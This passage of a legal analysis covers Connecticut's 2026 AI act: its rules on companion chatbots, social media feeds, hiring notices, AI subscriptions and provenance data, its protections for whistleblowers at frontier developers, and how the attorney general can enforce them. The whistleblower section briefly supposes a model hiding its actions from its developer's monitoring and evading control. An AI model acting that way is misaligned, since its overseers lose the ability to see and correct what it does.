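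Even if she won that argument, CUTPA would require her to show a financial loss. A paid subscription or a gift that the companion asked for would probably qualify. Lost sleep would not, so a family whose child used a free app would usually have no claim. By contrast, California's companion law lets anyone harmed by a violation sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus attorney's fees, according to Davis Polk.

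Families can also sue without relying on the act. Faegre Drinker describes a federal case in Florida in which the court let product liability and deceptive practice claims proceed against Character.AI over a child's suicide. Sections 5 and 6 do not take away such claims, which are likely to be worth far more than a refund to a family whose child has been seriously harmed.

### Social media feeds from 2028

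Section 39 of the act also regulates social media, starting a year after the chatbot rules. It applies to platforms that recommend users' posts, videos or images as a significant part of their service. A platform may show a personalized feed only if it has used reasonable methods to establish that the user is an adult, or if a minor's parent has given verifiable consent. Minors can still search, read private messages and see posts from accounts they follow.

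By default, minors also get at most one hour a day of personalized feeds and no notifications about recommended posts between 9 p.m. and 8 a.m. Strangers cannot message them or view their posts. A parent can change the time limits. Each day, minors must also see a health warning that fills three-quarters of the screen for 30 seconds, and a smaller version appears after three hours of use.

Tong has less power here than his role in the rest of the act might suggest. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that, unlike California and New York, Connecticut did not authorize any agency to write rules on acceptable age checks. Tong does decide how platforms must present their annual figures, which include average daily use by age and hour of the day. That could make the figures useful as evidence. If a platform reported that its 14-year-old users averaged four hours a day, he would have reason to ask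 how its one-hour limit worked.

The first figures, due by 1 March 2028, may disappoint Tong because they cover 2027, when neither the consent rule nor the default settings were in force. Platforms will have usage data for that year but may have little to report about consent.

Tong will also have to share enforcement with private plaintiffs. Davis Polk (2026), the Future of Privacy Forum, and Wiggin and Dana all read section 39, which lacks the word "solely", as open to private suits. But most social media accounts are free, so many families would struggle to show a loss of money or property.

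### Free speech and age checks

Courts have already blocked laws that resemble parts of section 39. The Future of Privacy Forum compares the one-hour limit to a Virginia rule that a court recently enjoined, and notes that Colorado's law on social media warnings was also enjoined. However, a federal court refused to block California's law on addictive feeds, according to Sidley. A challenge to section 39 before January 2028 would still not be surprising.

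Many of the companion rules concern what chatbots say. A company could argue that Connecticut is punishing speech for its content when it restricts praise, romance or an invitation to come back tomorrow, and that vague terms will make operators censor too much. The legislature did not define "inappropriate emotional dependence" or "disordered eating", and an operator worried about encouraging disordered eating might block a sensible conversation about dieting.

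The state could reply that section 6 regulates the design of a commercial product for children. It leaves adults free to have romantic chats, requires precautions instead of penalizing individual statements, and covers manipulative techniques only when they are meant to prolong use. The intent requirement makes the rule easier to defend, though it also makes cases harder for Tong to win. The suicide protocol and the AI notices are probably safer from legal challenge than the ban on excessive praise, the vaguest item on the list.

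Supporters have mostly given political answers. In the Connecticut Governor's Office's *Governor Lamont Signs Legislation Establishing Youth Online Safety Protections* (2026), Governor Ned Lamont said the bill struck "a good balance" between protecting children, treating workers fairly and promoting innovation, and Tong called it a step towards "reclaiming parental control". IBTimes UK's *Connecticut Lawmakers Pass Landmark Bill Banning AI Sex Chatbots for Minors* (2026) reported that legal experts considered Connecticut's companion rules the most restrictive in the country. Other states have made similar choices. The Associated Press' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) reported that New York was enacting "farther-reaching restrictions" by late October. The popularity of such rules does not make them constitutional, but a company can no longer avoid them by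 leaving Connecticut.

Sections 4 to 6 do not require anyone to verify age. But an operator has a defense if it has reason to believe a user is an adult, and it risks a lawsuit if it overlooks signs that a user is a child, so many operators will want some form of proof. Critics of age checks worry that adults will have to identify themselves before they can talk to a chatbot about private matters. An operator could avoid checking ages by giving every user the protections meant for minors, but this would make the product blander for adults.

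The act protects people's data better on social media than on companion apps. Under section 39, a social media platform must delete information collected for an age check immediately after the attempt, and may not use it for anything else unless another law requires it. Sections 4 to 6, which cover companion apps, have no such rule, although people may tell a companion more than they would post online. The state's general privacy law can fill that gap only for the companies it covers.

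Tong has not said what kind of age check would satisfy him. On 8 September, his office opened an investigation into the owner of the messaging app Kik, partly over "lax age assurance practices", according to the Connecticut Attorney General's *Attorney General Tong Announces Investigation Into "Predator's Paradise" Kik Messenger App* (2026). Kik is not an AI companion, and the allegations also cover content moderation, but an operator that relies on a self-reported birth date should still expect his office to ask why it thought that was enough.

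## AI in hiring and dismissal

The two employment rules that Tong listed together in September are enforced differently. Only the attorney general can sue an employer that fails to notify people about automated decisions. Applicants and workers can enforce the discrimination rule themselves, first through the Commission on Human Rights and Opportunities, the state's civil rights agency, and then in court.

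| | Notice duties | Discrimination rules |
|---|---|---|
| Sections of the act | 7–12 | 13–14 |
| Start | Technology deployed on or after 1 October 2027 | 1 October 2026 |
| Who brings the case | The attorney general | The applicant or worker |
| Where it begins | Superior Court | The human rights commission |
| What the case must show | The employer gave no notice, or an incomplete one | The employer discriminated because of a protected trait, such as age or race |

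### Which tools require a notice

The notice rules apply to technology that processes personal data and produces an output, such as a score or ranking, that is a substantial factor in an employment decision. Résumé screeners and scored video interviews can qualify. A spreadsheet that only stores candidates' names does not qualify, but one with formulas that rank the candidates might.

The definition also mentions outputs that "materially influence" a decision. *Connecticut Enacts New AI Legislation*, a summary by the law firm Kilpatrick, notes that the legislature left this phrase undefined. A manager could therefore claim that he saw a score and ignored it. Tong's office could compare the scores with the decisions. If the manager almost never hired anyone with a low score, the scores probably influenced him, though he could answer that he and the software were judging the same qualifications.

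Ropes & Gray, another law firm, says the exemption for scheduling, safety and productivity monitoring separates managing work from judging people. A warehouse doesn't need to give notice when it uses software to count the boxes each worker packs. If the software then uses those counts to list workers to dismiss, the warehouse needs to notify those workers.

The start date may create a loophole for older tools. The notice rules apply to an employer that "deploys" the technology on or after 1 October 2027, and the act defines "deploy" as putting it into use. An employer that installed a résumé screener in 2025 could argue that it deployed the tool then and never has to give notice. Tong could reply that section 10 refers to deploying a tool to generate an output about a particular person, so the employer deploys the screener each time the tool ranks an applicant. Tong's reading makes more sense,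 because the employer's would reward companies for installing software before the deadline. The legislature could have prevented the argument by writing "uses" instead of "deploys".

### What the notice must contain

Before it makes the decision, the employer must give the applicant or worker a written notice that states:

1. that it has deployed the technology;
2. the purpose of the technology and the nature of the decision;
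3. the technology's trade name;
4. the categories of personal data it will analyze, and how it will assess them;
5. the sources of the data;
6. the employer's contact information.

The fourth item will probably cause the most trouble, because many employers buy this software without knowing how it weighs the data. Section 8 therefore requires developers to give employers the information they need, but only if the developer marketed, configured or sold the tool for such decisions. An employer that asks a general chatbot to rank résumés must still write the notice, but may not get this information from the chatbot's developer.

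A developer can agree by contract to take over the employer's notice duties. Tong might then have to sue the developer if nobody sends the notices. Either company can withhold trade secrets, as long as it tells the person concerned that it is withholding something and why.

Section 9 requires a shorter disclosure for tools that interact directly with people, such as a chatbot that conducts a first interview. The employer must tell the person in plain language that they are dealing with such a tool, unless that is obvious.

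The notice gives applicants no way to challenge the result. According to an official analysis from the Connecticut General Assembly, the April version of the bill would have required employers to give the main reasons for an adverse decision and explain how much the software contributed. It would also have let people check and correct data they had not supplied themselves. The legislature dropped all of these provisions. Colorado's revised AI law, by contrast, includes a right to human review of adverse decisions, according to Marmor, Serafino and Sisto (2026), in *Connecticut Enacts Comprehensive AI Legislation*, an alert from the law firm Holland & Knight.

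### An invented case: the résumé-ranking tool

Suppose a Hartford insurer receives 400 applications for a job handling claims. Its software scores every résumé, and the recruiter reads only the top 40. A 58-year-old applicant with long experience ranks 212th and receives a rejection email.

If this happened in November 2026, she might never learn that software had ranked her. She could still complain of age discrimination if she suspected it.

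If it happened in November 2027, the insurer should have notified her before rejecting her. The ranking was clearly a substantial factor, since nobody read her résumé. An adequate notice could be short. It would name the product, explain that the product compares the work history and skills in each résumé with the job description, state that all the data came from the application, and give an address for questions. The separate disclosure in section 9 probably would not apply, because a tool that ranks uploaded files in the background is not intended to interact with applicants.

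If she received no notice, she could complain to Tong but could not sue over it herself. He would have to prove that the insurer used the tool without notifying her, but not that the tool was biased or that she deserved the job. Because the insurer owed each applicant a notice, a court could reasonably count 400 violations, for a maximum penalty of $2 million at $5,000 each.

Her discrimination case would start with a sworn written complaint to the commission, as set out in Casemine's online copy of *Conn. Gen. Stat. § 46a-82*. If 100 of the 400 applicants were over 50 and only four of them reached the top 40, the older group's success rate would be 4%. The rate for the 300 younger applicants, who took the other 36 places, would be 12%. Those figures would support a claim of disparate impact, meaning that an apparently neutral method excludes a protected group at a much higher rate. The insurer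 might answer that the younger applicants had more relevant qualifications. She would also need the insurer's records to calculate the rates.

The insurer could not use the software as a defense, but it could offer evidence that it had tested the software for bias. Paul Hastings, a law firm, thinks this provision mainly concerns disparate impact claims. The commission or court may consider how good, recent and broad the testing was, what it found and what the employer did about it.

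A vendor's old test on applicants for sales jobs would therefore help the insurer very little. A recent test on its own applicants would help much more, especially if it had led the insurer to stop the software from using graduation years, which reveal age. Connecticut employers generally may not ask for graduation dates on an initial application, but many people include them on their résumés. If the insurer's own test had found the gap and the insurer had kept using the software unchanged, the test would help the applicant instead.

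The April version would have been tougher on employers that never tested. It required the commission or court to consider both evidence of testing and a lack of testing, whereas the act permits but does not require them to consider evidence of testing. The legislature also dropped an express ban on using these tools in a way that "has the effect" of causing discrimination. An applicant who cannot show that an employer meant to discriminate must therefore rely on the state's existing discrimination law.

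Once the commission releases a complaint, the person who filed it can sue in Superior Court under *Conn. Gen. Stat. § 46a-100*, which Casemine reproduces. Lawyers at Ogletree Deakins write on LexBlog that the act leaves this right in place.

She might also pursue the software company, because Connecticut law already forbids anyone to aid a discriminatory employment practice. In an interview for *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026), employment lawyer Michael Goldfarb said courts were letting claims against vendors proceed, including one against the software company Workday. But he said this "doesn't take the employer off the hook".

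In practice the notice could matter most as evidence for a discrimination case, since she would learn from it which product to ask about and what data it used. The April version made failure to give advance notice a discriminatory practice in itself, so she could have complained to the commission about a missing notice without waiting for Tong.

### When Tong can act on biased hiring

Tong can also challenge biased hiring software under section 3-129g, a 2021 civil rights statute cited in his February memorandum on existing laws, according to Mondaq's *Old laws new tricks*. The statute, printed in the Connecticut General Assembly's *Chapter 35 Attorney General* (2026), lets him sue over a "practice or pattern of conduct" that deprives people of their legal rights.

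One rejected applicant would probably not be enough for Tong to act. If the insurer had used the same tool for thousands of applications, he could demand its records and seek damages, which the court would have to distribute to the people harmed. He would be unlikely to get a fine, because the statute allows civil penalties, of up to $2,500 per violation, only for interference with constitutional rights. He also cannot use the statute against state agencies, so it does not cover the state's own hiring.

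Tong cannot sue under this statute while the commission is considering a matter with the same parties and alleged facts. If the 58-year-old had already complained to the commission, the insurer would argue that Tong must wait. He could reply that he was not a party to her complaint and that his case covered many other people. A narrow reading of "same parties" favors Tong, but the restriction would then rarely apply, since the state is not usually a party to an applicant's complaint.

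### Sixty days to correct a violation

Under section 12, Tong may give an employer 60 days to correct a notice violation, counted from the day the employer receives his cure notice. He can send one only if he decides that a correction is possible. Ropes & Gray and Kilpatrick describe the cure period as discretionary, which matches the word "may" in the act. His office has already used cure notices under the state's privacy law.

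The duties begin on 1 October 2027, and the cure option covers only violations that occur by the end of that year, a window of 92 days. Tong can send the cure notice after the window closes. An employer that failed to notify an applicant on 31 December 2027 could receive a notice on 1 March 2028 and have until 30 April to respond. If the employer first broke the rule on 1 January 2028, Tong could sue without considering a cure.

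Some violations may also be impossible to correct. The insurer had to notify applicants before it rejected them, and it cannot do that afterwards. Tong has not said what he would accept as a cure. He might let the insurer send late notices and reconsider the 360 résumés that nobody had read if the job were still open, but he could reasonably decide that no cure was possible if it had already hired someone.

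Under the April version, if Tong sent an employer a notice and it failed to correct the violation within 60 days, he would have had to sue. The act lets him decide whether to sue.

### Summaries that do not match the act

Two law firms published summaries in early June that could mislead employers about these protections, because each summary describes a provision that is not in the act. Faegre Drinker's *Connecticut Enacts Comprehensive AI Regulation* (2026) describes a mandatory cure period, and Marmor and colleagues describe a safe harbor program.

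| Published description | What the legislature enacted |
|---|---|
| A mandatory cure period from 1 October 2026 to 30 September 2027 (Faegre Drinker) | An optional cure notice for employment notice violations that occur by 31 December 2027 |
| A presumption of reasonable care for companies that comply, and a defense for those that find and correct violations (Faegre Drinker) | Nothing of the kind in the employment sections |
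| A safe harbor program for businesses that use AI (Marmor and colleagues) | No such program |
| Explanations of adverse decisions and a chance to correct personal data (Marmor and colleagues) | Only a written notice before the decision |

The cure period Faegre Drinker describes would not help employers with the notice rules, because it would end the day before those rules begin. The firm's mistake could do more harm to a company that sells AI subscriptions, which might wrongly expect a guaranteed chance to correct a violation in late 2026.

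The source of this error is unclear. Faegre Drinker also refers to a definition of "algorithmic discrimination", but the term is not in the law, as Marmor and colleagues correctly report. The firm may have drawn on a bill from an earlier year. But it is right that bias testing does not give employers a safe harbor.

The Holland & Knight error is easier to trace, because the program was in section 37 of the April bill before the Senate removed it. A business that used AI could have proposed guidelines to the Department of Consumer Protection, with an independent check of participants at least once a year. The department would have had 180 days to approve or reject them. Participants that followed approved guidelines would have counted as complying with CUTPA and the state's privacy law. Participants accused of a violation would have had at least 10 days to correct it.

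The program could have weakened Tong's position considerably. He enforces the employment notice requirements through CUTPA, so an employer in the program might have argued that following its guidelines was enough, even if it had sent no notices. Without the program, employers have no approved guidelines to cite in their defense.

### Telling the state about AI layoffs

The federal Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act requires large employers to give 60 days' notice of plant closings and mass layoffs. Since 1 October 2026, Section 26 of Connecticut's AI Act has required employers that send such a notice to the state's Labor Department to disclose whether the layoffs are related to their use of AI "or another technological change".

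Ropes & Gray describes this duty imprecisely when it writes that employers must disclose whether AI "informed the decision". An insurer that replaces its claims staff with AI has to answer yes even if a manager chose every person to dismiss. A factory that closes because of falling sales could truthfully answer no, even if software chose who would leave first. From October 2027, though, the factory would owe the workers chosen by the software a notice under section 10, because dismissal is an employment decision.

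Many layoffs fall outside section 26. The Connecticut Department of Labor's *WARN* page explains that the federal law covers employers with at least 100 full-time workers. A mass layoff of 50 to 499 people counts only if it affects at least 33% of the site's workforce. An office of 200 people would normally not have to tell the state if it cut 60 jobs because of AI, but would if it cut 70.

Employers' answers could also be vague, because the legislature did not define "related" and a single yes-or-no question would not distinguish AI from other technology, such as a new conveyor belt. The Labor Commissioner decides the form of the disclosure and could ask for more detail. In late November 2026, the list of layoff notice contents on the department's page still did not mention AI, though the department may collect the answer separately.

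Section 26 names no enforcer or penalty. The legislature made violations of the employment notice rules an unfair trade practice but did not do the same for Section 26, so Tong cannot seek a fine that way. If an employer refused to answer, the Labor Department could ask again and might then ask Tong, as the state's lawyer, to seek a court order. He would be relying on his general role, and a court might question whether he could enforce the duty without clearer authority. California added its own AI disclosure rule, signed on 30 September 2026, to a layoff law that already had penalties, according to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*.

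Connecticut's disclosures may be more useful to researchers than to Tong. The act also directs a University of Connecticut institute to study AI's effect on the workforce, including layoffs, according to the Ogletree Deakins lawyers. Giella, citing figures from the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray and Christmas, reported that employers nationwide cited AI for 142,393 job cuts in 2026 by early December, up from 54,694 at the same point in 2025. Employers may have reasons to exaggerate or hide AI's role when they announce job cuts, and Connecticut's disclosures will have the same weakness if nobody checks them.

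## Subscriptions, synthetic media and frontier developers

The act names no enforcer for the layoff disclosure, but it lets Tong sue over three other sets of duties that began on 1 October 2026. These cover AI subscriptions, provenance data in AI-generated media, and protection for whistleblowers at companies that train the most powerful models. His September advisory mentions none of them, and none gives companies a right to correct a violation before he sues.

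### The narrower subscription rule

Section 1 of the CART Act originally applied to anyone who sold Connecticut residents an AI product by subscription. It never took effect in that form because House Bill 5222, a long consumer protection bill, replaced it. The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sHB 5222* (2026) explains that the replacement consists of "substantially similar provisions" for certain providers of generative AI. The legislature finished voting on the bill on 6 May, five days after Senate Bill 5 passed. LegiScan's *CT HB05222* (2026) records votes of 145 to 5 in the House and 35 to 1 in the Senate. The governor signed the bill on 2 June, six days after signing the CART Act.

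The replacement covers far fewer companies. According to Inside Privacy's *Connecticut Extends AI Regulation to Subscriptions* (2026), a provider must comply only if it makes a system that generates images, audio or video, has more than one million monthly users, and is open to the public for personal use. A text-only chatbot is exempt no matter how many people pay for it, and so is a small image app. Many popular general chatbots also generate images, so the rule still covers products that many people pay for.

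Summaries by the law firms Morrison Foerster (2026) and Davis Polk give the old scope of section 1, as the legislature first passed it. A small company that relied on them might prepare notices it does not have to give, though this would cost it little.

The written notice must cover limits on images, transcription and tokens (the fragments of text AI companies count to measure usage). It must also cover limits the company may impose because of the subscriber's actions, and any right the company has to remove features or make them worse. The subscriber must accept the terms in writing before the first payment.

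These details matter more for AI than for most subscriptions. PYMNTS's *Connecticut Makes AI’s Fine Print a Consumer Protection Issue* (2026) notes that AI plans combine a regular fee with token allowances, image limits and access to particular models, all of which can change quickly. Two people who pay $20 a month for the same plan six months apart may get quite different products.

### When the limits change at renewal

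In a hypothetical case, a Bridgeport resident signs up on 5 October 2026 for a $20-a-month assistant that writes text and makes images. The assistant has three million monthly users. In December, the company wants to make the plan less generous. The table shows which terms the company must mention in its renewal notice.

| Term | At sign-up in October | At renewal in December | Must the renewal notice mention it? |
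|---|---|---|---|
| Images per month | 500 | 200 | Yes, the limit has changed |
| Switching subscribers to a weaker model | The company has no right to do this | The company may do this | Yes, the right is new |
| Slower service at busy times | The company may do this | The company may do this | No |
| Suspension for breaking content rules | The company may do this | The company may do this | No |

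The company must get her written acceptance before it takes the December payment. An email telling her that continued use counts as agreement would not be enough, because the acceptance has to come from her. A ticked box would probably be enough, although section 1 does not specify a form. If she ignores the request, the company cannot lawfully renew her plan on the new terms.

This is stricter than the state's general law on automatic renewals. Since 1 July, that law has required annual reminders and easy cancellation, according to *How Connecticut’s New Law Protects Consumers From Unexpected Subscription Charges* (capitoldispatch). A subscriber who ignores a reminder normally stays subscribed.

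The rule is less clear when nothing changes. Section 1 barred a renewal unless the company "has provided" a notice and the consumer has accepted it. A strict reading could require a new acceptance every month. The more sensible reading is that the October acceptance still counts, because a renewal notice with no changes would have nothing to list.

The company might also try to avoid the December notice by changing the limit earlier. If it had told her in October that it could change any limit at any time, it could cut her allowance from 500 to 200 images on 20 November. In December it would argue that the limit was already 200, so nothing had changed at renewal. Tong could answer that one term began with 500 images and the next with 200. He has the better argument, but even if he won, he could not use this rule to make the company restore the 500 images, because the rule only requires companies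 to disclose their limits, however low they are.

A case about a missing notice should be fairly easy to prove. Tong's office would need the sign-up page, the renewal message and the billing records. The original section prohibited companies from renewing "a subscription with a consumer", which suggests a court should count each unlawful renewal as a separate violation when setting the fine.

PYMNTS's *Connecticut Requires AI Companies to Disclose Subscription Limits* describes a federal class action by Karl Kahn, of Washington, D.C., who alleges that the usage limits on two of Anthropic's Claude Max plans were difficult to understand. Under the new rule, a Connecticut subscriber with the same complaint would have to ask Tong to act, and Tong could act only if the product also generated images, audio or video.

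### Labels inside AI-generated files

A company that must notify subscribers will usually have to add provenance data too, because both rules use the same threshold of one million monthly users and the same definition of generative AI. The provenance rule, Section 15, also covers free products. It does not cover text, so an AI-written news article does not need provenance data.

The data must let a consumer assess whether the company's system made or materially altered an image, recording or video. The legislature did not say exactly what the data should contain. For example, the file for a realistic generated picture of a flooded street in Hartford might carry a record naming the generator. Viewers might see nothing on the picture itself and would need software to read the record.

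Minor edits made with an AI tool, such as cropping or brightening a real photograph or removing background noise from a recording, do not require provenance data. Replacing one person's face with another's would almost certainly be a material alteration.

Companies have to include provenance data only "to the extent commercially and technically reasonable", and they must use reasonable methods to make it hard to remove. This wording leaves a lot of room for argument. Metadata is easy to add to a file, but a screenshot doesn't preserve it. A watermark hidden in the pixels can survive a screenshot, but it may be less reliable and cost more to develop. The act's definition of provenance data accepts either approach, so a company could argue that metadata is enough. Tong could reply that metadata is too easy to remove, since taking a screenshot is enough to lose it.

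The legislature named one standard, from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry group that develops signed records of a file's history. Companies must use reasonable methods "including, but not limited to" the coalition's standard, which could mean that the standard is compulsory or that it is only an example. A company that uses it will be much safer than one that invents its own system, but the act does not guarantee that using it is enough.

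Developers that let people download their models have a harder problem, since users can delete the code that adds the data. Tong would probably have to accept that a developer cannot control every copy, but he could still ask whether the version on the developer's own website worked properly.

The exception for business-to-business sales may leave a larger gap. Suppose a photo app with five million users licenses its image generator from an AI lab. The lab could say it only sold the generator to another business. The app's owner could say section 15 doesn't apply to it either, because the section covers only those who create, code "or otherwise produce" a system, and the lab created the generator. Tong's best answer is that the finished app is also a technology that generates images, and the app's owner produced it. If a court disagreed, neither company would have to label the pictures. Games,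 certain interactive experiences and tools used only for upscaling, noise reduction or compression are also exempt.

Even good labels may not reach the people who need them. Davis Polk's *Connecticut's AI legislation* (2026) notes that California's law, unlike Connecticut's, also requires large platforms to detect and label AI-generated content and generator companies to offer a free detection tool. If a social media site strips the data from the flooded-street picture, its users will see an unlabeled image, and the site will not have violated section 15.

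The rule is at least easy to test. Without a subpoena or a complaint, Tong's staff could start by generating a few pictures on a public website, inspecting the files and seeing what remains after ordinary editing.

### Employees who report catastrophic risks

Section 2 protects employees of frontier developers who report serious dangers. It does not require a company to test its models for safety, publish a safety plan or delay a release, so it gives Tong little control over the AI race he criticized in September.

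A foreseeable, material risk counts as catastrophic if a frontier model would contribute significantly to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The model must also do one of two things:

- give expert-level help with creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- act without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

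The definition excludes many serious harms. If a chatbot contributed to 60 suicides over a year, they would not count as a single incident. A fall in share prices does not count as property damage. The definition also excludes risks from information that is publicly available elsewhere in much the same form.

Morrison Foerster also notes that California and New York include a model evading its developer's or user's control in their definitions of catastrophic risk, but Connecticut does not. The omission is odd because the act's definition of a "covered employee" includes people who assess the risk that a model will deceive its developer. If one of them discovered that a model had hidden its actions from the company's monitoring system, her report would qualify for the special protection only if she had reasonable cause to link the problem to a catastrophic risk. The section separately protects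 all employees for actions that the state's general whistleblower law already covers.

Section 2 forbids a developer to "make, adopt, enforce or enter into" a rule, policy or contract that allows retaliation. Davis Polk writes that developers may not retaliate against covered employees, but the section does not ban retaliation directly. If a company with no policy allowing retaliation fired one researcher after she reported a danger, it could argue that it had not broken section 2. Tong could argue that the dismissal enforced an unwritten policy. His reading fits the section's purpose much better, but the legislature could have avoided the problem by banning retaliation itself.

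Developers must also tell covered employees about their rights. They can either display a notice at work and send equivalent notices to new and remote staff, or give every covered employee a written notice each year and collect acknowledgments.

By 1 January 2027, developers with annual revenue above $500 million, counting their affiliates, must set up an anonymous channel for reports. An engineer might use it to report that a model gave expert-level help with a pathogen during an internal test and her manager ignored the result. The company must give her reasonable updates on its investigation, so it needs a way to reply without learning who she is, such as a numbered account on a reporting website. Officers and directors must receive the reports and updates at least quarterly, but anyone accused of wrongdoing may not see the report about them.

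Developers do not have to send these internal reports to Tong, so he may never hear about the pathogen test unless the engineer or a colleague contacts his office. California and New York give officials and the public more information, as Davis Polk and Morrison Foerster explain.

| | California | New York | Connecticut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large developers must publish a safety framework | Yes | Yes | No |
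| Developers must publish transparency reports | Yes | Yes | No |
| Protection for whistleblowers in the frontier AI law | Yes | No | Yes |
| Evading human control can count as a catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes | No |

House Bill 5222 lets the Department of Consumer Protection approve up to five "independent verification organizations" in a pilot program, according to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research. But section 2 does not require a frontier developer to submit a model to one.

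The largest AI labs have most of their safety staff outside Connecticut. Section 2 applies to anyone "doing business in the state" and does not expressly limit its protection to employees who work there, but a lab could object that Connecticut has no authority over how it treats an engineer in San Francisco. Tong would have a much stronger case if the engineer worked remotely from Stamford.

### Why an order may matter more than the fine

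The maximum penalty is $1,000 per violation. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, even 1,000 violations would cost at most $1 million, or 0.2% of a year's revenue, and the biggest labs earn far more. Fines of that size are unlikely to change a large developer's plans.

An injunction could be much more disruptive. Tong could ask the Superior Court in Hartford to order a company to create the missing channel or stop enforcing an unlawful contract. He could perhaps ask it to reinstate a dismissed employee, since the court can grant any equitable relief. If the company disobeyed, the judge could hold it in contempt.

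Section 2 also prevents the company from postponing the order by appealing. Courts can often suspend other injunctions during an appeal, which may take a year or more. An order that took effect the following year would be almost useless to an employee trying to warn directors about a model due for release in March.

If the state wins, it can also recover its investigation costs, expert fees and reasonable attorney's fees. This removes one reason to avoid small cases, because the state would otherwise have to spend large sums on AI experts to collect a few thousand dollars. It would still bear the costs of any case it lost.

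Tong's position is in some ways stronger here than under CUTPA, because Section 2 lets him sue developers in his own right, without a request from the Commissioner of Consumer Protection. But the section gives him no power to demand documents before he sues, and the commissioner's subpoenas may not be available because the legislature did not make these violations an unfair trade practice. He may therefore depend on employees to bring him evidence, though the section does not plainly forbid their employer to fire them for it.

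### No known case by early December

A search of news coverage from 1 October to early December 2026 found no violation notice, investigation or lawsuit under the act. Tong's office may have started work it has not announced. Two months is also a short time to build a case, and the rules on AI companions had not yet taken effect.

Tong did take up AI in other ways during those months. On 13 October he and Consumer Counsel Claire Coleman, who represents utility customers, asked the state's utilities regulator to review how electricity and water companies use AI. Greenwich Free Press' *AG Tong and Consumer Counsel Coleman Petition PURA for Probe* lists storm response, customer systems and grid operation among the subjects for review. They asked the regulator to use its own authority over utilities, so the petition does not depend on the CART Act.

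Tong came closest to using the act in the bankruptcy of Character.AI, whose app lets people chat with invented characters. On 24 November he announced that he and other attorneys general had objected to the sale of the platform and its users' private chats. Greenwich Free Press' *CT Attorney General Tong Challenges Plan to Auction off Character.AI Users’ Private* reported that the sale covered more than 21 million U.S. accounts, including over 2.1 million belonging to minors. The objection relied mainly on existing privacy and consumer protection laws, but the states also warned that the service would commit further violations once new chatbot laws, including Connecticut's, took effect on 1 January 2027.

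Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC won the auction for the Character.AI platform with a bid worth more than $32 million, according to the Character.AI Team's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reported that state regulators were still resisting the deal ahead of a December court hearing.

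If the court approves the sale, the buyer will soon have to follow the companion rules for its Connecticut users. In 2025, Character.AI stopped letting under-18s have open-ended chats (Giella, 2026, *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*). A new owner that reversed this policy to win back users could hardly claim it had no reason to think they were minors, because it would have bought the account records showing that they were.

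## Using older laws against AI harms

Tong had explained the legal basis for the Character.AI objection nine months earlier, in a memorandum of 25 February 2026. Three months before the CART Act became law, he argued that Connecticut already regulated AI, because a company that discriminates, misleads customers or misuses their data breaks the law whether it acts through an employee or a program.

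At the time, Tong had little besides older laws to rely on. The legislature had twice failed to pass a broad AI law, according to The Daily Campus' *CT Attorney General Issues Warning* (2026). In April, the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, on its blog Privacy World, still considered Senate Bill 5 "unlikely to pass". Officials in Oregon and New Jersey had already published similar guidance, according to Sheppard Mullin's *Connecticut's AI Advisory* (2026). The 11-page memorandum is not binding, according to *AG Confirms Existing State Laws Cover AI Use* (2026) by CBIA, the state's main business association. It gives Tong's reading of the law, and a judge could disagree.

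### The laws and the conduct they cover

Tong's memorandum covers civil rights, privacy, data security, consumer protection and antitrust law. The table lists the AI uses he discussed alongside what the state can seek in court.

| Law | AI uses in the memorandum | What the state can seek | Can a harmed person sue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil rights laws | Biased decisions on jobs, housing, loans, insurance or health care | Orders, and damages for a pattern of violations | Yes, often after a complaint to the human rights commission |
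| CTDPA | Training on personal data without proper notice, or using sensitive data without consent | Orders, and up to $5,000 per wilful violation | No |
| Data security and breach laws | Leaks of personal data, including through an AI system's answers | Orders and civil penalties | Not for a missing breach notice |
| CUTPA | False claims about products, fake reviews, exploitative pricing in emergencies | Orders, repayment, and up to $5,000 per wilful violation | Yes, after a loss of money or property |
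| Antitrust law | Using algorithms to fix prices, divide markets or rig bids | Orders, damages and civil penalties | Yes, for three times the loss |

The civil rights laws matter most where the CART Act has no rules. Suppose a landlord in Waterbury uses a screening program that gives low scores to anyone who would pay with a housing voucher. The CART Act's rules on automated decisions cover only employment, so they would not help a rejected applicant. But *Algorithmic Accountability* (2026), a guide to the memorandum by the software vendor Captain Compliance, notes that Connecticut's protected characteristics include a lawful source of income. The applicant could complain to the human rights commission. If the landlord had screened hundreds of people this way, Tong could sue over the whole pattern under section 3-129g, the civil rights statute he can also use against biased hiring.

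Tong can also enforce federal discrimination law, according to Privacy World. Although the Trump administration had withdrawn earlier federal guidance on AI, he noted that the Fair Housing Act and the other statutes behind it were still in force, The Daily Campus reported. For lending, National Law Review's *Connecticut AG Issues Memorandum on Application of Existing Laws to AI* (2026) also cites federal rules on credit-denial notices, which require lenders to give specific reasons for refusing a loan even if a model made the decision. Rejected job applicants will learn less under the CART Act because the legislature dropped the duty to explain adverse employment decisions.

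The privacy rules apply earlier, when a company collects data and trains a model. Since 1 July 2026, companies covered by the CTDPA have had to state in their privacy notices whether they collect, use or sell personal data to train large language models. According to Privacy World, Tong wrote that a developer that buys a dataset from a data broker must also make sure the Connecticut residents whose data it contains received proper notice. This could be very hard to check if the data had passed through several brokers.

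Companies may use only data that is adequate, relevant and reasonably necessary for the purposes they disclosed. A shop that collected addresses to deliver parcels may not be able to train a model on them. According to *Old Dog, New Tricks* (2026), by the Paul Hastings lawyers Charfoos and Reed, a shop that wants to add that purpose must tell customers and let them withdraw their consent. Companies need consent before an AI system processes sensitive data. Orrick's *Connecticut attorney general releases guidance on application of state and federal laws* (2026) lists children's data, precise location, race, religion, sexual orientation and citizenship status as examples.

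Companies must also assess the risks in writing before they use AI for some kinds of profiling, such as scoring people in ways that could cause financial injury or unlawful discrimination. Tong's office could ask for the assessment early in an investigation. If the company had predicted the harm and done nothing, the assessment would be strong evidence against it.

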